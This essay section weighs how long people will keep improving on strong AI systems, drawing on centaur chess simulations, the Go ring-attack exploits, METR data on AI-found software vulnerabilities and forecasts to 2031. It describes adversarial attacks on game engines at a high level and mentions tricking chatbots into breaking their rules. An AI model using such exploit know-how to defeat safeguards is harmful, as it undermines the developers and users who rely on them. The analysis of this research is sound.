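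A team can also beat both its members by averaging their numerical estimates. If the truth is 10 and the estimates are 8 and 12, the average is exactly right. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) compares a weighted average with the better estimate in each case, and shows that the average can beat the better estimate only if both members get some weight. Donahue and colleagues exclude such gains by assuming that the team's error always lies between its members' errors. Their impossibility results therefore apply best to choosing between answers, as a centaur does when it picks one of two chess moves.

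### A simulated centaur

Shoresh and Loewenstein built such chess teams entirely from programs. The human part was played by Maia, a network trained to predict the moves of strong club players rated about 1900. Its partner was Leela Chess Zero, which had learned from self-play. Neither searched ahead. When they proposed different moves, a chooser picked one of the two. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw.

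| Who chose the moves | Average score per game |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.3515 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 |
| Strong engine choosing between them | 0.501 at most |
| Trained chooser | 0.5435 |
| Approximate oracle | 0.799 |

In this version the two players were about equally strong, and choosing between their moves at random gave a score between their individual scores. The engine that chose between their moves would have scored 0.942 playing its own, but it was much less useful as a chooser. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. A move that is best for a strong player may lead to a position that Maia and Leela cannot play well.

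The trained chooser learned from game results, and its input was only the position, not the two moves. It apparently learned which player to pick in which kind of position, but no simple rule explained its choices. Features such as the number of pieces or the safety of the king each had little effect on them, and a chooser that could only add up such features always picked the same player.

The researchers then replaced Leela with three successively stronger networks and strengthened the opponent to match. With the first, both the engine and the trained chooser still improved on Leela alone. With the other two, only the oracle did, and its gain was considerable. The oracle used Maia's moves sparingly, which suggests that a few important decisions accounted for most of what Maia could add.

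The gain available to a perfect chooser (possible synergy) can therefore remain after the gain available to a chooser with limited information (achievable synergy) has disappeared. In the opening example, possible synergy is 3 points no matter how badly people choose. Useful disagreements are rarer with a stronger partner, so a chooser has fewer examples to learn from and more chances to interfere wrongly.

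The oracle's score is weak evidence of how much real people could add, though. For each move, the oracle played the game out against an exact copy of the opponent and chose the move that led to the better result. No centaur has that information about the opponent's replies, and with it, a second option can help even if it isn't especially human. A fair control would pair Leela with another machine as strong as Maia.

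Maia also only approximates human play. It matches human moves a little over half the time and, unlike the freestyle players, cannot study its partner's weaknesses or ask for deeper analysis of a promising line. The simulation may therefore understate what a good centaur could achieve, even though the oracle overstates it.

### Why an attacker needs only one weakness

An attacker has a much easier choice than a teammate. An engine gets little practice in self-play at rare positions such as large rings, and mistakes there barely lower its win rate. If rings appear in one Go game in 1,000, losing every such game would lower an engine's win rate by only 0.1 percentage points, so ordinary test games would hardly reveal the flaw.

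An attacker can steer every game towards a flaw, so the flaw's rarity no longer protects the engine. The engine has to play soundly in every position an opponent can steer it into. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of position that self-play has barely explored, each with an independent 0.5% chance of containing a serious flaw. The chance that none of them contains one is 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%. The attacker needs to find only one flaw, although that can still take a very large search.

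The same knowledge is far less useful to a teammate. Someone who could rescue KataGo from every ring would raise its win rate in ordinary games by at most 0.1 percentage points, but could save nearly every game against an opponent who used the ring attack.

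## Forecasts of how long human contributions will last

A forecast of how long people will keep improving on strong AI systems has to start from how long they have done so already. People can reasonably disagree about when a contribution period starts and ends, so the table below gives the events that mark each period's start and end as well as its length.

### Contribution periods so far

| Task | AI alone passed the best people | Last documented human improvement | Length |
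|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, with engine help | 1997, Deep Blue beat Kasparov; or 2006, Deep Fritz beat Kramnik | 2017, Edwards beat Lobanov with a move that engines rejected | 20 or 11 years |
| Go, against the engine | March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol | 2024, Pelrine won with the large-ring attack | At least 8 years |
| Two-player no-limit poker | January 2017, Libratus beat four professionals | None | None recorded |
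| Heuristic programming contests | December 2025, ALE-Agent won a four-hour contest | None (Dębiak's win came five months earlier) | None recorded |
| Records in mathematics | October 2022, AlphaTensor's method for 5×5 matrices | 2026, Sawin sharpened an OpenAI model's result on unit distances | At least 3½ years |

These lengths are all lower bounds, because another case could turn up. If an amateur beat the current KataGo next month, the period for Go would grow from eight years to nearly eleven. The empty entries for poker and programming may mean that people can no longer contribute, or only that few have tried since.

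The choice of end event can matter even more. Pelrine had help finding the weakness he used. If the person has to find it unaided, the obvious end event for Go is Lee Sedol's win on 13 March 2016, one day after AlphaGo had won the match. Counting Ryan Li's win with the Flying Dagger would extend the period to eight years again, but the engine he beat lacked the known fix for that opening. In chess, human–engine teams last had a clear lead in games of about an hour in 2007, a decade before Edwards's correspondence win.

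The start date is just as debatable. Juul (2010) quotes Kasparov in *Kasparov on Human and Machine Chess* as saying that matches between people and computers held little interest before 1994 or after 2004, which would make the chess period 13 years. The start date also depends on whom the machine has to beat. According to Collins's *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Kasparov rated the computers of 1977 above all but the top 5% of people. In mathematics, each problem has its own start date. Gerbicz took eight days to beat AlphaEvolve's announced record, while the figure of 3½ years covers the whole field.

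The periods appear to be getting shorter partly because the recent ones have had less time to run. A period that began in December 2025 can't be longer than a year yet, whereas in chess, late cases have had decades to appear.

A crude calculation gives a starting point for the forecast. Suppose a period has lasted T years so far and the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in it. The chance that it lasts at least another t years is then

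T / (T + t)

For mathematics, T is a little over four years. The formula gives a 67% chance that people are still improving on AI results at the end of 2028 and a 45% chance at the end of 2031. For Go, it gives 84% and 68% for the same dates. These figures are probably too high, because they assume that both periods are still running and that AI isn't improving faster than before.

### Has AI sped up discovery?

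If AI systems had become much better than people at finding improvements, and many people were using them, the total number of improvements should have jumped. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked for such jumps in data up to August. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some errors probably remain.

The clearest jump is in software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could use. Researchers reported 9 in the file-transfer program cURL in all of 2025 and 36 by 24 June 2026. For OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, the count rose from 6 to 39 by early August, and METR confirmed that AI found at least 18 of the 39. Databases of flaws that attackers have used grew much more slowly, perhaps because attackers take time to exploit newly discovered flaws or because many of the new finds are minor.

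Mathematics had sped up somewhat. The number of combinatorics papers posted each month roughly doubled between January and July 2026, from 377 to 743, but that count is a poor measure of their quality. A better measure of progress is mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 open problems. People resolved just under two of them a year from 2019 to 2025. In the months after Green's December 2025 revision, three more were resolved in whole or in part, two of them with AI. METR's data end before OpenAI's October release, so the acceleration in mathematics is surely larger now.

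METR tracked seven long-running optimisation efforts and found no clear acceleration. One is the chess engine Stockfish, which has gained about 675 rating points from better software since 2013, or around 50 a year. Its developers have credited a language model with only one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI systems contributed five improvements, which made up a fairly small share of the total progress.

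This is some evidence that people still do much of the work of improving optimised software, including a chess engine that plays far better than any of them. It isn't conclusive, because developers may not mention AI help and AI companies may keep their best optimisations private. The total would also stay steady if AI contributions were rising about as fast as human ones were falling.

### Why human contributions might disappear

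Developers can now fix some weaknesses quickly. Libratus, a poker program, computed answers to its opponents' favourite bets overnight, and its opponents had no comparable way to find new weaknesses. In Go, however, researchers answered each repair to KataGo with a new attack that worked. A fast repair therefore removes one exploit, but it ends the period in which humans can contribute only if the developers can find the next exploit before anyone else does.

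They may soon be able to, because AI systems have become good at looking for flaws. METR quotes Anthropic's account of engineers with no formal security training who asked its model Mythos Preview to find ways of taking over a computer remotely. The next morning, they had a complete, working exploit. A person who hunts for weaknesses by hand now competes with a search that anyone can leave running overnight. In Go, a program had already outdone people at finding weaknesses by 2022.

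The human part of AI research results is also getting smaller. Levent Alpöge worked on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but according to Anthropic, the person who asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem was Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician. Sumner then left the mathematical choices to the model. METR points out that a simple prompt can hide expertise that went into training the model, choosing the problem and verifying the answer. But none of those is the kind of idea that Gerbicz contributed.

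AI systems that check each other may still share blind spots. In *The End of Mathematics* (2026), Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, notes that three groups produced very similar proofs of Feige's 1/e conjecture, a problem in probability, almost simultaneously. Two of the groups disclosed that AI had found the result. Litt concludes that the models and their users seem to be solving the same problems. In an earlier interview with Epoch AI, he said that different models tend to solve the same benchmark problems, and that the three or four good models are much less diverse than mathematicians.

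If so, a person might add more to a model than a second model would, as the picture-sorting experiments by Steyvers and colleagues also suggested. But developers can make models more varied, as Zahavy and colleagues did with ten versions of AlphaZero. So it seems companies could copy the human advantage in diversity once they had a reason to pay for it.

### Why they might persist

An attacker needs only one weakness, and each new system may bring new ones. The vision transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained, for example, lost to both ring attacks and the Flying Dagger. As companies release systems for more tasks, people have more systems to attack that nobody has tested thoroughly.

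This argument is stronger evidence that gaps will exist than that people will find them. The ring attack took thousands of GPU-days to discover. A developer can run the same search before releasing the system. Attackers would also have less time against a system that keeps learning than Pelrine had against KataGo or the Dota 2 players had against OpenAI Five.

People's other apparent advantage is in judging work and choosing goals. Newer models did no better than chance at picking the AI safety proposals that experts preferred, even after large gains in mathematics. This is the best current evidence that some abilities lag well behind others, though the reason is less clear. If the problem is a lack of feedback, companies could collect experts' judgements and track which projects worked, and the gap might close within a few years of a serious effort.

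Litt doubts that people will always have to check that a computer-readable statement matches the original problem. Many mathematicians think they will, but he sees no reason why models couldn't do this well. He also sketches a future in which, from 2029, models build theories and propose conjectures too, while people perhaps direct computing power towards questions they find interesting. He says this is a future to avoid, not a prediction. The workshop he was speaking at supplied the premise of superhuman mathematics.

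Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, takes up that last role in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026). He objects that asking what will happen to mathematics treats mathematicians as spectators, and asks instead what they want to happen. Scott Aaronson, who published the essay on his blog, describes its theme as a final stronghold where people impose their will about which mathematics is interesting.

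The role of choosing questions could last indefinitely, but for a reason that has little to do with skill. If mathematicians choose the questions because the subject is theirs, no AI system can show that they chose wrongly, and the fact that they choose isn't evidence that they choose better than an AI system would. Their choices would count as a contribution in the sense used here if, for example, they led to more useful mathematics ten years later than a model's choices did.

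### Keeping a job without beating the AI

A person can keep a job without being better than AI at anything, so employment doesn't by itself show that human contributions will last, though people often cite it as evidence. The standard economic explanation is comparative advantage, the principle that each worker should do the work that requires giving up the least valuable alternative work.

Suppose an AI system can draft 30 contracts or check 60 in an hour, while a lawyer can draft one or check 10. If the lawyer spends an hour checking 10 contracts, the AI can use the ten minutes it would have spent checking them to draft five more. Employing the lawyer therefore increases total output, even though the AI is better at both tasks.

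Comparative advantage guarantees that people have something useful to do as long as AI capacity is scarce, but not that they will earn enough to live on. The lawyer's hour is worth ten minutes of the AI's time, so if those ten minutes cost $1, nobody who can rent more AI time will pay the lawyer more than $1 for the hour.

Bottlenecks can protect wages better. A radiologist might spend ten minutes reading each scan and five minutes talking to doctors and signing the report. If software cuts the reading to one minute, the total falls from 15 minutes to 6, and the same staff can handle 2.5 times as many scans. Whether the hospital needs more radiologists or fewer depends on how many more scans doctors order.

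In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. Bolt (2026) reports in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* that Hinton now admits his forecasts about jobs were wrong. Radiologists still have jobs, but that doesn't show that they improve on the software's readings.

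Sometimes, how long people keep a job depends on how long the public distrusts the machine that could replace them. In *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* (Conversations with Tyler, 2017), Kasparov recalls that people once thought lifts without operators were too dangerous, and that it took a major strike in New York to change their minds.

Employment can also end abruptly after a long decline in what people add. In *What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), the economist Tyler Cowen imagined someone who helps a program read medical scans. For thirteen years this person corrects the program's mistakes, though each year it takes longer to find one, and then one day they add nothing, which economists call zero marginal product. An employer who doesn't measure how the program performs without the person might not notice for years.

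### How earlier predictions fared

Cowen was mainly writing about chess. In November 2013 he thought human–engine teams were close to a "flip point" at which the person would stop helping. He expected it to come first in fast games and later in correspondence chess, and it did.

Cowen was less accurate about which human skills would last. He listed four: steering the engine's search, noticing where engines disagree, managing time and preparing opening traps. He expected all but noticing disagreements to become harder to use as engines improved. Yet opening preparation still accounted for most of the teams' wins in 2014 and for Edwards's win in 2017. Cowen also thought people in many fields would follow up disagreements for a long time, but AI systems such as ProofCouncil can now partly do this themselves.

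In April 2017 Cowen asked Kasparov whether a person with a set of programs was still better than the strongest program alone. "There's no doubt about it," Kasparov replied, provided the operator was good. He was probably right about slow games at that date, but his certainty was unjustified because nobody arranged the match that would have settled it. Wei, in *The geek shall inherit the earth*, asked whether Kasparov's formula, in which a weak player with a better process beats a strong player with a worse one, would work in other fields. It has worked poorly there. In the trial with a customised GPT-4, a better process helped doctors a great deal, but they still did no better than the AI alone.

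Kasparov also gave Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, a decent chance, though under 50%, of winning at least one game in ten against a computer if losses didn't count. At Stockfish's average rate of improvement, the computer would have gained roughly 450 rating points since then from software alone, so the same bet would look much worse today.

Forecasts about mathematics failed in the other direction. In March 2025 Litt offered Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, three-to-one odds that AI would not, by 2030, produce number theory papers without human help that were as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that Litt conceded in August 2026. No AI system had yet met the terms, but he expected one to do so very soon.

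Litt had assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. He now thinks the models do excellent work on a fairly small part of what mathematicians do, and that they still lack many human skills but compensate with superhuman abilities elsewhere. If he is right, AI can pass people on the usual measures while people still have plenty to add to its work. Relying on a skill the models lack is still risky, because they may not need it.

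The writer Benjamin Todd found the same error on a larger scale when he scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and by a small margin.

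| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Todd: the same kind of achievement by December 2027 | 7% chance | September 2026 |
| Todd: best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
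| Todd: best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |

Todd attributes part of his error to misreading slow starts. On many benchmarks, progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expects 10% to become 12% will greatly underestimate progress. It is easy to make the same mistake about human contributions by seeing AI systems solve 2% of some kind of problem and concluding that they won't soon solve the other 98%.

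Some forecasts predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, AI automates all coding and then reaches superintelligence within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. Todd adds that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Forecasters most underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can score the answers. Those errors are a good reason to expect faster change on similar tasks, but a weaker reason to expect it on tasks that depend on judgement that can't be scored this way.

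### What AGI forecasts add

Current forecasts mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which forecasters define in different ways. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind defines it as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He suggests training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and testing whether it can derive general relativity. In October 2026, Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

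In April, Hassabis said AGI was very likely within five years, and in June he gave a range of three to five years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). His October range of two to three years moved the near end about eight months earlier and the far end about 20 months earlier. Kanchwala notes that outlets disagree about some of his earlier figures. His DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave "minimal AGI" a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg has used that term for a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, which is a much lower standard than matching the best people.

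Both men helped found a company that builds these systems, but Todd found that company leaders' six-month predictions usually came true in six to 18 months, which is a reason not to dismiss the two men's forecasts because of their positions. Multiplying Hassabis's two to three years by the same factors, one to three, gives a range from late 2028 to late 2035, although a rule based on short forecasts may not hold for longer ones.

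A panel of experts and superforecasters expected far slower progress, with a median date of 2050 for AGI, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The panel's definition requires AI to outdo the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The members answered in April and May 2026, before that summer's results in mathematics. Lee contrasts this forecast with the *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it, leaving no clear way to grade the prediction.

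The arrival of AGI, when AI alone matches people across most tasks, would be closer to a start event than to the end of human contributions. Even an exact date for it wouldn't establish when those contributions will end. In chess and Go, people went on contributing for years after AI alone matched them. A system with every human ability would make fewer errors for a teammate to correct, but it could still have a blind spot that an opponent could exploit. AGI could also shorten the periods of human contribution that follow it by automating the search for blind spots.

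### Probabilities for 2028 and 2031

Each probability below is the chance that at least one qualifying case occurs in the calendar year shown and becomes public by 30 June of the following year. The probabilities are the author's judgement, based on the record and the crude formula above and adjusted for faster AI progress. Another reasonable person's estimates could easily differ by 20 percentage points.

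| Contribution | What would count | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an exploit | Without AI advice or an automated search, a person finds a method that wins at least 10 of 20 recorded games against a superhuman game-playing system less than two years old | 40% | 20% |
| Carrying out an exploit that a machine found | After studying a program's attack, a person wins at least 3 of 10 games announced in advance, without help during play, against that year's strongest public Go engine at 4,096 visits or more | 65% | 45% |
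| Improving an AI result | A person proves a better value than an AI system's record, states that the main idea was their own, and the best public model fails to match it in 24 hours without seeing their work | 65% | 35% |
| Choosing or judging in a team | In a test of at least 1,000 decisions, planned in advance, experts with an AI beat the same AI given equal computing power, although it beats the experts working alone; the result has less than a 1% probability of arising by chance | 45% | 25% |

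**Finding an exploit.** This estimate depends mostly on how often companies let the public play against a strong, fixed system. When OpenAI did this with Dota 2, players found a winning method in four days. The estimate is lower for 2031 because developers will probably run automated attacks on their own systems before release, and a weakness that a machine found first doesn't count. The forecast covers only games. If it also counted tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, both figures would be well above 90%.

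**Carrying out an exploit that a machine found.** The forecast is void unless someone trains a new attack and has a person try it, because without that test it would mainly measure interest in Go. It assumes that newly trained attacks still beat each improved network, as they did from 2022 to 2024. The main doubt is whether a person could still copy the attack, since future attacks may be too delicate, as the gift attack mostly was for Pelrine.

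**Improving an AI result.** AI systems now hold so many records that people need only a small chance of improving each one to have a good chance of improving at least one. Suppose people make serious attempts on 200 of them in a year, and each attempt has a 0.5% chance of producing something the best model would miss. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995^200, or 63%. If the chance per attempt falls to 0.2% by 2031, the chance of at least one success falls to 33%. Both inputs are guesses, and the number of attempts could drop sharply if mathematicians lose interest in improving machine results. The 24-hour test excludes records that survive only because nobody has asked a model to beat them.

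**Choosing or judging in a team.** The estimate assumes that in 2028 models will still be fairly poor at some kinds of judgement that lack an automatic score, and that researchers will run large enough tests of those judgements. Most existing experiments use other tasks and would fail the rule. A single success would also be enough for the forecast to come true. The chance that the average team in a year's experiments will beat a stronger AI is much lower, perhaps 5% for either year, because teams have consistently lost so far.

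If one of the last two forecasts fails, the other probably will too, because a model that reliably recognised its own weak ideas would be better at mathematical search and leave a human teammate less to correct. The safety-proposal test is an easy way to get early warning of this. If a model passes the estimated human score of 77% before the end of 2027, and does comparably well on a fresh set of proposals, the 2028 figure for teams should fall to about 25% and the figure for improving AI results to about 50%.
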